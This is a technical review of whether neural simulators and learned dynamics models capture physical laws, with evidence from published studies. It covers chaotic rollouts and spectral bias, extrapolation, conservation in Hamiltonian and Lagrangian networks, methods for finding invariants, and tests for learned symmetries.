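For the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, the error growth rate λ is about 0.9. A starting error of one in a million grows as e^(0.9t), so it reaches order one at t = ln(10⁶)/0.9, or about 15 time units. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds fewer than 8 units. With the same starting error, a perfect computer solving the exact equations would also lose the true path after about 15 units, so losing it then is not evidence against a network.

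*Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (Duraisamy, 2026) uses this scale to help explain why neural weather models succeed. A small error doubles only about three to five times over a ten-day forecast. But one operating period of a rotating detonation engine lasts 10,000 to 100,000 Lyapunov times.

But most failed rollouts go wrong sooner than chaos alone would explain. In Duraisamy's experiments on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the networks' errors typically grew a few times faster than the Lyapunov exponent implies. *Staying on the Attractor* (Dai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in three-dimensional turbulence. When two accurate simulations started 5 per cent apart, their correlation took six turnover times (the time a large eddy needs to turn over) to fall to 0.5. A learned simulator with one-step errors of the same size failed after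 about one turnover time.

To find out why, Dai and colleagues added small deviations to the flow and measured the factor by which one step multiplied them:

| Deviation | True dynamics | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, mostly at the smallest scales | 0.417 | 1.04 |
| A pattern like the simulator's own error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| The most amplified pattern found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |

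Viscosity quickly removes small ripples from a real fluid, but the network preserved them. The patterns it amplified most were also almost unrelated to those the fluid amplifies most. Every training example came from the flow's attractor, so the data didn't include the fluid's response to deviations from it. The Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow, specify that response. These errors are therefore better evidence than the failed rollout that the network hadn't learned the law.

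### What to test when the path is unpredictable

Beyond the predictability limit, a good simulator should still produce motion with the right long-run statistics. Testers can check whether it visits each region of the attractor as often as the true system does, and whether it divides energy among large and small scales in the same way (the energy spectrum). *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) makes matching such statistics the goal of training.

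A simulator needs to match these statistics, but matching them doesn't show that it can forecast. A program that replayed training snapshots in random order would match them perfectly without predicting anything. Duraisamy therefore distinguishes between sampling an attractor and predicting where on it the system will go next.

A learned simulator can be accurate near the attractor and still be wrong elsewhere. *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) describes a learned version of the Lorenz system that accurately reproduced the long-run distribution on the attractor. When the researchers started it from 1,000 points spread over a much larger region, some runs settled permanently at a point where the true system has no resting state.

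A simulation can also fail while a single summary number looks normal. One of Dai and colleagues' models kept its total energy in the normal range for 674 steps, but its flow stopped changing at step 86. In another, the flow kept moving with normal energy, but its enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid swirls, rose to twenty times the correct value.

### Neglected small scales

Any field can be written as a sum of waves. In turbulence and similar systems, the short waves (those with high wavenumbers) are usually weak. If a wave has a thousandth of the main wave's amplitude, missing it entirely adds only a millionth as much squared error as missing the main wave, so correcting the mistake barely lowers the training loss.

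Networks also learn short waves more slowly than long ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Duraisamy trained a network to reproduce a sum of four waves of equal strength. The wave with wavenumber 15 took 158 times as many training steps to learn as the wave with wavenumber 1.

Errors in these neglected fine-scale waves eventually reach the large-scale pattern because nonlinear equations multiply waves together. For example, the product of waves with wavenumbers 40 and 42 contains a large-scale wave with wavenumber 2.

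*PDE-Refiner* (Lippe, Veeling and colleagues, 2023) made this the leading explanation for why rollouts stay accurate only briefly. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, an ordinary network's predictions stayed highly correlated with the truth for about 75 seconds of simulated time, and a network four times as large extended this by only 5 per cent. The PDE-Refiner method makes a first prediction, then repeatedly adds noise to it and removes the noise. Each round uses weaker noise, so later rounds have to recover fainter components. With three rounds, its predictions stayed highly correlated with the truth for about 98 seconds. The advantage disappeared on a grid too coarse to represent short waves, which supports the explanation.

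*On conditional diffusion models for PDE simulations* (2024) found that PDE-Refiner greatly overestimated the short waves as a rollout moved away from its starting state. A more recent refiner, *ReAl* (2026), generates several rollouts from the same starting state and rewards corrections that keep the whole forecast accurate.

Flows with more energy at small scales are harder for learned simulators to run stably. *Only Linear Constraints Survive Coarse-Graining* (2026) ran a neural operator, a network that maps a whole field to a later one, for 2,000 steps on two flows. The network's final stability score was 0.96 on the flow where small-scale waves, those above wavenumber 16, held 0.0048 per cent of the energy, and 0 on the flow where they held 18.3 per cent.

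Dai and colleagues' results suggest that neglected small scales are only part of the cause. The team collected states away from the attractor, some from the simulator's own rollouts and some by searching for inputs that made it fail, and used a conventional solver to compute what the fluid would do next from each one. Fine-tuning on a few hundred of these states raised the median time to failure from 21 steps to 721, or about 36 turnover times. The best competing method reached 110 steps. Adding the same amount of ordinary simulation data gave only 47, so most of the benefit came from showing the network how the fluid responds to deviations from the attractor.

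The training loss still underweighted the small scales. In the original simulator, the error near the smallest scales reached three times the signal, and Dai and colleagues conclude that this distorts a rollout's statistics but does not determine when the rollout fails. The two explanations may suit different systems. Lippe and colleagues measured how long predictions stayed accurate in one-dimensional systems, whereas Dai and colleagues measured when a three-dimensional flow stopped being physically possible.

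Large pretrained models can also predict the energy spectrum accurately over long runs. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that many learned simulators diverge after 10 to 20 steps, but their version of Walrus still matched the spectrum of fluid mixing at time 70, except at the shortest wavelengths.

### Stable without the law, unstable with it

Damping is an easy way to keep a rollout stable. The model in *Invertible continuous latent dynamic for long-term data assimilation in complex physical systems* (2026) reproduces the main frequency at which a flow sheds vortices. It does this by suppressing the chaotic small structures, which leaves a steady cycle. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026) reports that a common smoothing constraint limits errors by damping all short waves, including those that make up a shock front.

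Clipping similarly keeps a simulator from blowing up by capping every velocity, however wrong its dynamics are. Some systems need neither technique. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) points out that a rollout can be stable indefinitely if the system settles into a steady state, because the target stops changing.

A rollout can fail even when the model has learned the law. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation damps short waves at a rate proportional to the fourth power of their wavenumber, so the shortest waves should vanish. Ainslie and colleagues calculated that advancing the exact linearised equation with Euler's method, at their grid spacing and time step, would instead make these waves grow about a thousandfold at every step. The learned models avoided this because their estimated rates of change were too smooth at short wavelengths, so their stability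 came partly from an error in how they approximated the equation.

Conventional solvers show the same problem in practice. Lippe and colleagues compared simulations of a two-dimensional turbulent flow with a reference simulation on a 2,048 × 2,048 grid. A solver with the correct equations but only a 64 × 64 grid stayed close to the reference for 2.8 time units. A network trained on reference data reduced to the same grid stayed close for 9.7. Rounding errors alone can also cause problems. The solver behind *TIDE* (2026), a collection of turbulence simulations, uses double precision because single precision slowly destabilises the smallest scales.

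A neural solver can fail even when it is given the right law. In *Towards Control of High-Frequency Instabilities in Sequential-in-Time Neural PDE Solvers*, Kuvakin, Lehner and colleagues (2026) gave a solver the exact equation for heat diffusion run backwards, in which a wave grows at a rate proportional to its wavenumber squared. In the time a wave with wavenumber 1 grows by 10 per cent, one with wavenumber 16 grows about 40 billion-fold. Fitting errors of around one in a million at each step were enough to ruin the solution. Few physical simulations are this sensitive.

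A rollout alone therefore can't show whether a network has learned the law. Dai and colleagues measured the network's response to a deviation over a single step, which gives more direct evidence because errors have no time to accumulate.

### Formulas outside the sampled range

Extrapolation is a separate problem, and it is easiest to study without any rollout. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) tested four tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained to fill in missing table entries by in-context learning from example rows. They generated tables from 316 physical equations and tested the models both on inputs from the same range as the examples and on inputs from a surrounding region that extended twice as far from the centre.

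The pretrained models beat six conventional methods within the training range, even after the researchers tuned the conventional methods. TabPFN-3, the best pretrained model, also ranked first outside that range, but the gaps between methods narrowed as all of them performed poorly. TabPFN-3's average rank with the largest tables was 8.47 among 26 entries, compared with 9.85 for the best conventional method.

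Tenachi and colleagues gave four models 200 noiseless points from a damped oscillator between times 0 and 2 and had them predict its values up to time 6. All four reproduced the oscillation where they had data, but after time 2 their predictions flattened to a constant within about half a period.

The models also failed to use two general features of physical laws. When the data contain no noise, a model's uncertainty should shrink as fast as its errors. Their uncertainty shrank more slowly, as if some noise always remained, so ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of the answers ended up containing nearly all of them.

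The other feature is units, which make many problems simpler than their number of variables suggests. For small swings, a pendulum's period depends on its length L and the strength of gravity g. The only combination of these with units of time is √(L/g), so the formula is fixed up to a constant. The models' errors tracked the number of variables, with no sign that they used units. The models received only numbers, so this shows that they did not infer dimensional structure from the values. They might use units if given them.

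### New parameters, sizes, forces and times

Different kinds of extrapolation require different things of a learned simulator. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is local, so the rule at each point stays the same on a longer domain. A network that had learned this rule could apply it there, while one that had learned patterns specific to the original length might fail. A new viscosity changes a coefficient, which the network must be given or infer. A new force adds a term that the training data may contain no information about. Running the simulator for longer is a problem only if errors accumulate or the system reaches states unlike those in the training data.

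Chu and colleagues tested models on frames from the same simulations, taken at wider or narrower time intervals than in training, which doesn't change the physical law. The five input frames show how fast the system is changing, so a model could in principle adjust to the new interval. Changing the interval typically raised error to 1.9 times its level in familiar conditions, and to about nine times for waves. Unfamiliar starting patterns raised it to only 1.3 times that level.

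One of the five designs was the General Physics Transformer, whose developers had varied the time step in training. More complex training data reduced the average error at unfamiliar intervals only from 0.436 to 0.424. Pretraining made results worse in 37.5 per cent of the combinations of design and equation.

Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators*, built more of the law into the model. For an incompressible fluid with velocity v, they wrote

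dv/dt = −N(v) + ν∇²v

The network N learns only how the fluid carries its own motion along, including the effect of pressure. A fixed numerical formula computes ∇²v, the smoothing by viscosity, and ν is the viscosity itself. A standard integrator then advances the flow. The researchers compared this with networks that learned the whole rate of change or the next state. With one type of neural operator, the errors relative to the size of the velocities were:

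| What the network learned | Familiar conditions | Longer times | New viscosity and starting flow | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 0.277 | 0.686 | 0.482 | 0.899 |
| Whole rate of change | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.128 | 0.304 |
| Separate terms | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.116 | 0.219 |

Most of the improvement came from learning a rate of change instead of the next state. Separating the terms helped further in most of the other network designs, but made extrapolation slightly worse in one. For a compressible gas, the separated model had a higher error than the whole-rate model in conditions like those in training (0.060 against 0.025), but a lower error in new conditions (0.057 against 0.076).

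The separated model also has an advantage over the others because its formula contains the new viscosity as a number. It extrapolates in viscosity because Gopakumar and colleagues already knew how viscosity enters the equation. In principle, someone could add a new force as another term. The network N can also be reused. The model learned the incompressible fluid faster when the researchers started training with a convection network from the compressible gas. That is some evidence that N had learned a reusable part of the physics, but the researchers had chosen which part it should learn.

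## Do learned dynamics models conserve energy and momentum?

A conserved quantity is a function of the state that stays constant as the system evolves. A frictionless spring keeps its energy, and bodies that act only on one another keep their total momentum. A model can predict every step accurately and still break such a law, as Euler's method shows. A spring with unit mass and stiffness obeys dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x, and its energy is (x² + v²)/2. An Euler step of length h gives

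next x = x + hv

next v = v − hx

Squaring and adding these, the cross terms cancel:

(next x)² + (next v)² = (1 + h²)(x² + v²)

With h = 0.1, the one-step predictions have an R² above 0.9999. But every error pushes the state outwards, so the energy grows by 1 per cent per step and reaches about 2.7 times its initial value after 100 steps.

The growth disappears if the computer updates v first and uses the new v to update x. The energy then stays within about 5 per cent of its starting value indefinitely, because this scheme exactly conserves x² + v² − hxv. It is the simplest symplectic integrator, a type of method that keeps a quantity close to the energy nearly constant over very long runs.

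Researchers study conservation in learned models in three ways:

- They measure drift in rollouts, usually as |E(t) − E(0)|/|E(0)|, where E is the true energy of the predicted state.
- They probe the activations for energy or momentum, although a network can encode energy without using it, as Liao and Cao's pendulum network did.
- They search trajectories for unknown invariants, which are functions that stay constant along each trajectory.

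### Hamiltonian networks

Some networks conserve an energy by design. In Hamiltonian mechanics the state consists of positions q and momenta p, and one function H(q, p), usually the total energy, determines the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

It follows that H stays constant, because its two sources of change cancel:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) + (∂H/∂p)(−∂H/∂q) = 0

In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) trained a network to estimate H, a single number, for each state. They differentiated this estimate with respect to q and p, and adjusted the network's weights until the derivatives matched the observed rates of change.

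On a simulated frictionless spring, a Hamiltonian neural network and an ordinary one had almost the same test error (0.036 and 0.037). In rollouts, however, the mean squared error in energy was 0.00038 for the Hamiltonian network and 0.17 for the ordinary one. On recordings of a real pendulum, which slowly loses energy to friction, the Hamiltonian network kept the energy roughly constant, and its test error was nearly three times the ordinary network's.

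A good model of real objects should usually predict that they lose energy. *LaWM* (2026) presents a model that learns from real video and adds learned forces to conservative dynamics. In 94 per cent of its rollouts of undriven motion, the energy never rose above its starting value, although a model that predicted that objects stop moving would also pass that test.

### Lagrangian networks

Hamiltonian networks need momenta as inputs, and momentum isn't always mass times velocity. Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, avoided this by learning the Lagrangian L(q, v), which in ordinary mechanics is kinetic minus potential energy. The motion obeys the Euler–Lagrange equation:

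d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q

Expanding the left side with the chain rule and solving for the acceleration a gives

a = (∂²L/∂v²)⁻¹ [∂L/∂q − (∂²L/∂q∂v) v]

For the spring, L = (v² − q²)/2, so the formula reduces to a = −q. If L doesn't depend explicitly on time, the quantity v(∂L/∂v) − L stays constant, and for the spring this is the energy. On a simulated double pendulum, the Lagrangian network and an ordinary network reached similar training losses, but over 100 steps the Lagrangian network's energy error averaged 0.4 per cent of the maximum potential energy, compared with 8 per cent for the ordinary network.

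Training is unstable because the formula inverts the mass matrix, ∂²L/∂v², and the accelerations become very large when this matrix is close to singular. Hamzaogullari and Ozakin (2026), in *Learning Relativistic Geodesics and Chaotic Dynamics via Stabilized Lagrangian Neural Networks*, added a penalty for negative eigenvalues of the matrix, which would mean negative kinetic energy. On the double pendulum, the penalty lowered the validation loss by 96.6 per cent on average. Without it, two of four networks learned too poorly to simulate the system.

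They also rescaled the inputs and chose GeLU, a smoother-performing activation function, and could then train on a triple pendulum. Three of their four test runs were chaotic and soon diverged from the true path. In the fourth, the average energy error was 0.58 per cent. For a pendulum on a spring, the energy error was 3.6 per cent after 50 seconds, so even the improved networks conserve the true energy only approximately.

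A learned Lagrangian can differ from the textbook one and still predict the same motion. For example, adding qv to a spring's Lagrangian doesn't change the spring's motion. *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026) attributes the mismatch between its learned and actual Lagrangians to this non-uniqueness. Hamzaogullari and Ozakin's double-pendulum network, however, learned the textbook Lagrangian up to a scale factor.

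### What built-in conservation shows about learning

A Hamiltonian network conserves its own H whatever its weights are, even before training, so conservation of H is not evidence of learning. The network has to learn which function to conserve, and the function it learns can differ from the true energy.

Suppose a network learns a spring that is 2 per cent too stiff, so that its H is (1.02q² + p²)/2. If the spring starts from rest at q = 1, the true energy of the predicted motion is 2 per cent too high each time the spring passes the centre, and correct again at the ends of each swing. This energy error never grows, but the learned spring oscillates 1 per cent too fast, so after 50 oscillations it is half a cycle ahead of the real one, on the opposite side of the centre.

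In general, the true energy drifts by as much as the gap between the true and learned energies changes along the path. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) point out that this gap can become large even when the derivatives of the learned energy are accurate, because training fits only those derivatives. They compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which estimate the state's rate of change directly and use an integrator to compute the trajectory. For a given trajectory error, the Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than the neural ODEs.

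Hamiltonian networks usually specify that velocity is the rate of change of position, which leaves only the acceleration to learn. Most of their advantage came from this simpler feature, and neural ODEs with the same specification did about as well on many systems. Hamiltonian networks still did better on systems described by angles, where the energy is a much simpler function than the acceleration.

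Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, gave both kinds of network the same number of parameters, data and integrator. The Hamiltonian network had less energy drift on both the pendulum and the orbits, and less angular momentum drift on the orbits. Its trajectories were also more accurate, so the lower drift doesn't contradict Gruver and colleagues' finding about energy.

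Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, ran models of three gravitating bodies for 2,000 steps, a hundred times the training length. The table gives the drift in true energy as a multiple of its starting value:

| Model | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.6 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
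| Ordinary network with a strong penalty for wrong energy | 0.011 | 0.33 | 115 to over 10,000 |
| Neural ODE | 0.08 | 300 to 4,000 | over 10,000 |
| Learned energy with a symplectic integrator | 0.40 | 2.7 | 7.1 |

Only the symplectic model stayed bounded, but its energy error was 710 per cent, so it did not come close to conserving energy. The penalty, which used the true energy, worked far better at first but only delayed the drift. The comparison changed both the network and the integrator, so it can't separate their effects. *Unlocked Backpropagation using Wave Scattering (2026)* shows how much the integrator matters. Over 5,000 steps of a learned oscillator, energy drift reached 0.11 for a Hamiltonian network with a standard integrator and 0.048 with a symplectic one. A scheme designed to conserve energy exactly kept the drift below 10⁻¹³, although the learned potential energy still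 had a typical error of 0.028.

Wang and colleagues also reversed the sign of gravity, so that the bodies repelled one another. The symplectic model was trained only on attraction and kept predicting it. A model that multiplied a learned force by the gravitational constant G followed the new law, because reversing G reverses the force by construction. A network that included this multiplication but didn't conserve energy also followed the new law, but it diverged over long runs. Conserving energy is therefore separate from representing how a force depends on its coupling constant, and the researchers built the structure for both into these models.

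A network that conserves energy may not conserve momentum. In a Hamiltonian network, total momentum changes at the rate −Σ∂H/∂qᵢ, summed over the bodies. This rate is zero only if H stays the same when all the bodies shift by the same amount, and the basic network has to learn that symmetry from data.

### Counting conserved quantities

Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks assume that an energy exists. Liu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Poincaré*, instead counted conserved quantities from trajectories alone. Each one confines the trajectory to states where it has a fixed value, which removes one dimension:

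conserved quantities = state variables − dimension of the region the trajectory fills

| System | State variables | Dimension filled | Conserved quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1 | 1 (energy) |
| Planet in a plane | 4 | 1 | 3 (energy, angular momentum, direction of the ellipse) |
| Chaotic double pendulum | 4 | 3 | 1 (energy) |
| Three bodies in a plane | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Measuring the dimension takes four steps:

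1. Rescale the data so that they spread equally in every direction.
2. Add random noise to a state on the trajectory.
3. Use a network, trained to undo such noise, to pull the state back. It can correct only the part of the noise that pointed away from the permitted region, since noise along the region leads to another permitted state.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count the directions in which the returned states barely spread. Each is a conserved quantity.

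The noise has to be larger than any measurement error but small enough for the region to look flat. With a suitable noise level, the method found the correct number of conserved quantities for all five test systems. Symbolic regression then recovered formulas for 10 of the 13 quantities.

The number of conserved quantities the method finds can reflect the data instead of the law. A double pendulum released with both arms at about 65° retraces a closed curve, so the method counts three conserved quantities, although the law has only one. Two of the six quantities it counts in the three-body system are the coordinates of the centre of mass, which stay constant only because the simulated bodies had no net momentum. Liu and Tegmark note that in a video, the colour of a pixel that is always black would count as conserved.

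A search for conserved quantities can also count the same law twice, because any function of a conserved quantity, such as the square of the energy, is conserved too. The later method in *AI Poincaré 2.0* (Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark, 2022) starts from the differential equations and requires the conserved quantities to be functionally independent, meaning that none is a function of the others.

### False discoveries

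Many methods for finding conserved quantities train a network to output a number that barely changes along a trajectory. The easiest way to do this is to output the same number for every state, so a useful invariant must also differ between trajectories.

Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, checks both properties. A candidate passes the first check if its standard deviation along a trajectory is below 1 per cent of its mean. It passes the second if its average varies between trajectories at least ten times as much as it varies within them. For two spring trajectories with amplitudes 1 and 2, the checks work as follows:

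| Candidate | Nearly constant within trajectories? | Varies enough between them? |
|---|---|---|
| x² + v² | Yes | Yes |
| (x² + v²)² | Yes | Yes, but it is the same law |
| 7 | Yes | No |
| x + 1,000 | Yes, within about 0.1 per cent | No |

The last candidate passes the first check only because a large constant inflates the mean. Something similar may have happened with the Lorenz system, where one formula varied by 0.046 per cent along trajectories but differed even less between them. Without the second check, Ray's method accepted such a formula as a law.

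Ray reports finding conservation laws in all four systems labeled as having them, with no false positives in the five labeled as having none. But the labels are unreliable. The five include the double pendulum, whose energy Liu and Tegmark's method detected, and the restricted three-body problem, which in its standard form conserves a quantity called the Jacobi constant, so a method that finds nothing in these two systems has missed a law.

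Some of the reported discoveries are doubtful too. Stiffness and mass differed between the spring trajectories, but the formulas could use only position and momentum. Trajectories of different springs cross, so a continuous function of position and momentum that stayed constant along all of them would have to have the same value everywhere. The accepted formula therefore can't be an exact law. The Hénon–Heiles system, which has fixed parameters, gives better evidence because the method recovered its exact energy function.

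### Accurate predictions with poor conservation

*Prediction Is Not Physics* (Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) tested both prediction and discovery on a projectile, a pendulum and a spring. The researchers trained a diffusion model, which generates each change of state by gradually removing noise from a random starting guess. Its pendulum rollouts had a mean squared error of only 0.00034, but the energy along a trajectory varied 36,000 times as much as in the true data. The ratios for the projectile and the spring were 7,500 and 23,000.

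These ratios make the errors look larger than they are, because the true energy varies only through rounding and solver error. The pendulum's predicted energy had a standard deviation of 0.023, while the energies of the starting states spanned a range of about 14. However, each trajectory lasted only about half a swing, and after every step the researchers nudged the model's state towards its starting energy, as estimated by another network, which helped it conserve energy.

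They also trained a network to find an invariant. Its loss penalised outputs that changed between successive states or varied too little between trajectories. When the loss also included a weak term tying the output to the true energy at the start, the output matched energy with an R² of at least 0.996 on all three systems. Without that term, R² fell to 0.71 for the projectile and to below 0.001 for the other two.

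Bukowski and colleagues conclude that constancy alone isn't enough to identify the energy. The short time step may also have contributed to the failure. A pendulum turning at 3 radians per second moves only 0.015 radians per step, so an output that followed the angle would change little between steps and incur little penalty. Swings to the left and right have equal energy, so the angle has no overall correlation with energy, which would explain the scores near zero. Penalising variation over the whole trajectory would rule this solution out. The team ran each experiment with only one random seed.

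A network with a more constrained structure can recover energy without such labels. The models in *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (2026) learn conserved quantities and predict trajectories together. Simple polynomials in their internal variables matched the energy with an R² above 0.944. The theory covers only energy-conserving systems observed as pairs of positions and momenta.

### An invariant learned from video

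Richard Bao looked for an invariant inside an ordinary world model that has no conservation built in. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) describes three copies of DreamerV3 trained on video of a frictionless pendulum, without physical labels. Bao searched polynomials in twelve internal coordinates for the one with the smallest ratio

variance within trajectories / total variance

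The resulting quantity correlated with the true energy at 0.967 to 0.975. For untrained copies, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91, so a high correlation alone is weak evidence of learning. The best ratio was at least 0.98 in models trained on a damped pendulum and at most 0.012 in those trained on a frictionless pendulum.

The damped models show that the search doesn't find invariants where none exist. But Bao measured these ratios while the models were receiving real frames, so any model that tracked the pendulum's angle and speed would contain a nearly constant energy, because the energy of the pendulum in the video is nearly constant. In rollouts, which test the model's own dynamics, the quantity drifted.

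To see whether the drift mattered, Bao moved the internal state z back towards the starting value C₀ of the invariant C at every step:

new z = z − α(C − C₀)∇C/|∇C|²

Here α sets the strength of the correction. For a spring with C = x² + v² and C₀ = 1, a full correction (α = 1) moves the state (1.1, 0) to about (1.005, 0). This repairs the amplitude but doesn't correct timing errors, so the spring can still be early or late in its swing.

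At the strongest setting, α = 0.4, the correction reduced the error over 50 predicted frames by 2.9 to 3.5 per cent in the three models. Correcting towards random polynomials instead raised the error by a median of 54 per cent and lowered it in only 7 of 60 tests. These results are modest causal evidence that drift in the energy-like quantity contributes to the models' errors. However, in one model, 3 of the 20 random polynomials worked better than the recovered invariant. Bao also fitted the invariant on the same trajectories used to test the correction.

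### Is approximate conservation approximate knowledge of the law?

Whether a model has learned the law depends on the kind of energy error it makes. A model that treats a spring as 2 per cent too stiff has a bounded energy error and follows a law of the right form with a slightly wrong constant. It is reasonable to say that this model has learned the law approximately.

The Euler simulation is different. Its motion closely matches that of a spring with slight negative friction:

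d²x/dt² = −x + 0.1 dx/dt

The extra force is small, so the simulation gets the spring's force approximately right. But the simulated spring's swings keep getting wider, while a true spring would repeat the same motion forever. A network with the same steady drift would have learned an approximate force law without learning that energy is conserved.

Physicists also use conservation laws that hold only for a limited time. Liu and Tegmark changed gravity from 1/r² to 1/r^(2+ε), with ε small, which makes a planet's ellipse turn by roughly ε per orbit. The ellipse's direction is then nearly constant until about 1/ε orbits, and their method detected that it stops being conserved. A learned model could also conserve a quantity only for a limited time. In the Euler example, the energy doubles in about 70 steps, so the simulation conserves energy well enough to be useful only in much shorter runs.

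Low drift can't establish that a model has learned the rest of the law. A model that froze every planet in place would keep energy constant, and Wang and colleagues' symplectic model stayed bounded even though it used an attractive force where the true force was repulsive. Drift tests can show that a model lacks a conservation law, but showing that its dynamics are right also requires checking the forces and the timing of the motion.

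## Do networks learn the symmetries of the systems they are trained on?

A symmetry is a change that doesn't affect how a system behaves. Rotating the whole solar system by 30 degrees, for example, would rotate the planets' orbits by 30 degrees but leave them otherwise unchanged. Many conservation laws follow from symmetries. Symmetry is also easier to test than accuracy, because a tester can compare a network's outputs for two related inputs without knowing the right answer for either.

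### Groups, generators and Noether's theorem

A system's symmetries form a group, meaning that performing one after another gives another symmetry and each has an inverse that undoes it. Rotations of the plane form a continuous group, since many tiny rotations add up to any larger one. A generator describes the tiny step, and for rotations it is the matrix A that turns (x, y) into (−y, x). Rotating by a small angle ε moves (x, y) to about (x − εy, y + εx), and the matrix exponential e^(θA) gives the rotation by any angle θ.

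A function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in the group,

f(gx) = g f(x)

When a system rotates, the forces should rotate with it, but its energy should not change. The condition for energy is therefore f(gx) = f(x), which is called invariance.

Noether's theorem, which Emmy Noether published in 1918, connects symmetries to conserved quantities. Suppose a system obeys the Euler–Lagrange equation, and its Lagrangian L(q, v) stays the same when each position q shifts by a small amount εK(q) and the velocities change to match. Then (∂L/∂v)K is constant:

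d/dt[(∂L/∂v)K] = (∂L/∂q)K + (∂L/∂v)(dK/dt) = 0

The first step uses the Euler–Lagrange equation. The resulting sum is the change in L per unit of ε, which is zero by assumption. The conserved quantity is momentum if K moves every body equally in one direction, and angular momentum if K is the rotation step (−y, x). A similar argument for shifts in time shows that energy is conserved.

Noether's theorem applies to continuous symmetries, not to reflections, and it requires the motion to come from a Lagrangian that has the symmetry. The force field (−y, x), which pushes a particle around the origin, is equivariant under rotation, but no potential energy produces it, and it keeps increasing the particle's angular momentum. A network that outputs forces directly could therefore pass a test of rotational equivariance and still violate conservation of angular momentum.

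### Measuring learned equivariance

Suppose a spring pulls equally in all directions, with force (−x, −y), and a network has learned (−x, −1.1y) instead. Rotating the input (1, 0) by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), for which the network returns (0, −1.1). For the original input, the network returns (−1, 0), and rotating that output by 90 degrees gives (0, −1). The two results differ by 0.1, so the network is not equivariant. A rotation by 180 degrees would not have revealed this, because both calculations then give (1, 0).

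Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid choosing an angle by measuring the effect of an infinitely small transformation:

Lie derivative of f = d/dθ [g(θ)⁻¹ f(g(θ)x)] at θ = 0

This method rotates the input by θ, applies the network, rotates the output back and measures how fast the result changes with θ. That rate is zero for an equivariant function. For the faulty spring it is (−0.1y, −0.1x), which has size 0.1 at every point a distance of 1 from the origin.

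The Lie derivative obeys the chain rule, so it can be split across layers. For two layers,

total error = error of layer 2 + (sensitivity of layer 2) × (error of layer 1)

In a deeper network, each layer contributes its own error, amplified or damped by the later layers. Contributions from different layers can cancel.

Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 image classifiers. The more accurate classifiers were more equivariant under small shifts of the image. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks, which are designed to have this symmetry, were no more equivariant than transformers. Larger models, more data and better training methods reduced the equivariance error more than a design change meant to reduce it. Much of the error came from aliasing, in which detail too fine for the pixel grid turns into false coarse patterns. Training can therefore produce approximate symmetry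 in a network that wasn't designed for it, at least for photographs.

### Searching for an unknown symmetry

These tests require a known symmetry group. *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery* (Yang, Walters and colleagues, 2023) introduced LieGAN, which searches a dataset for the generators of its symmetry group. One part of LieGAN transforms training examples by e^(wA), where w is random and A is a learned matrix. A second part, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the transformed examples from the originals. The first part adjusts A until the discriminator can no longer do this well, and a penalty prevents the transformation from leaving every example unchanged.

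On simulated orbits of two bodies, the matrix LieGAN learned matched the true rotation generator with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. On data from particle collisions, LieGAN approximately recovered the six generators of the Lorentz group, which are the rotations and changes of velocity in special relativity. It was set to learn seven generators, and the extra one rescales energy and momentum together, which isn't in the group.

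LieGAN can only find symmetries that act as matrices on the measured quantities. *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (Yang, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2023) introduces a successor, LaLiGAN, which also trains an encoder to map the data to new coordinates where a matrix may suffice. For a pendulum, whose paths in angle and momentum aren't circles, it learned coordinates in which a stretched rotation preserved the paths. In a predator-prey model, one generator moved each state to another on the same trajectory. If the dynamics respect such a transformation, it amounts to letting time pass. Every system whose law doesn't change over time has that symmetry, so finding it reveals little about the particular law.

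The encoder can also create false symmetries. If it maps every state onto the line x = y, a generator that shifts (x, y) in the direction (2x − 2y, y − x) leaves all the data in place and looks like a symmetry. Yang and colleagues constrained the encoder to prevent this. More recent methods, including *LieDiscover* (2026), search for generators as explicit formulas and apply them to differential equations such as the heat and wave equations.

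### Symmetry of the data or of the network?

LieGAN analyses a dataset, so its result doesn't show what a network trained on that dataset has learned. *LieGG* (2022) instead extracts symmetry generators from a trained network. The symmetries of the dataset can differ from those the network has learned, and either can differ from the symmetries of the underlying law.

For rotations, LieGAN is guaranteed an exact match only if the data are spread evenly over all orientations, which real data often aren't. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) found strong asymmetry in every benchmark dataset it examined, and warns that networks without built-in symmetry can look accurate on ordinary test data but fail on transformed inputs. In Yang and colleagues' two-body experiment, an ordinary network reached a lower training loss than the equivariant ones. But on test data with a different distribution,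 its mean squared error was 0.085, compared with 0.000064 for a network with LieGAN's symmetry built in.

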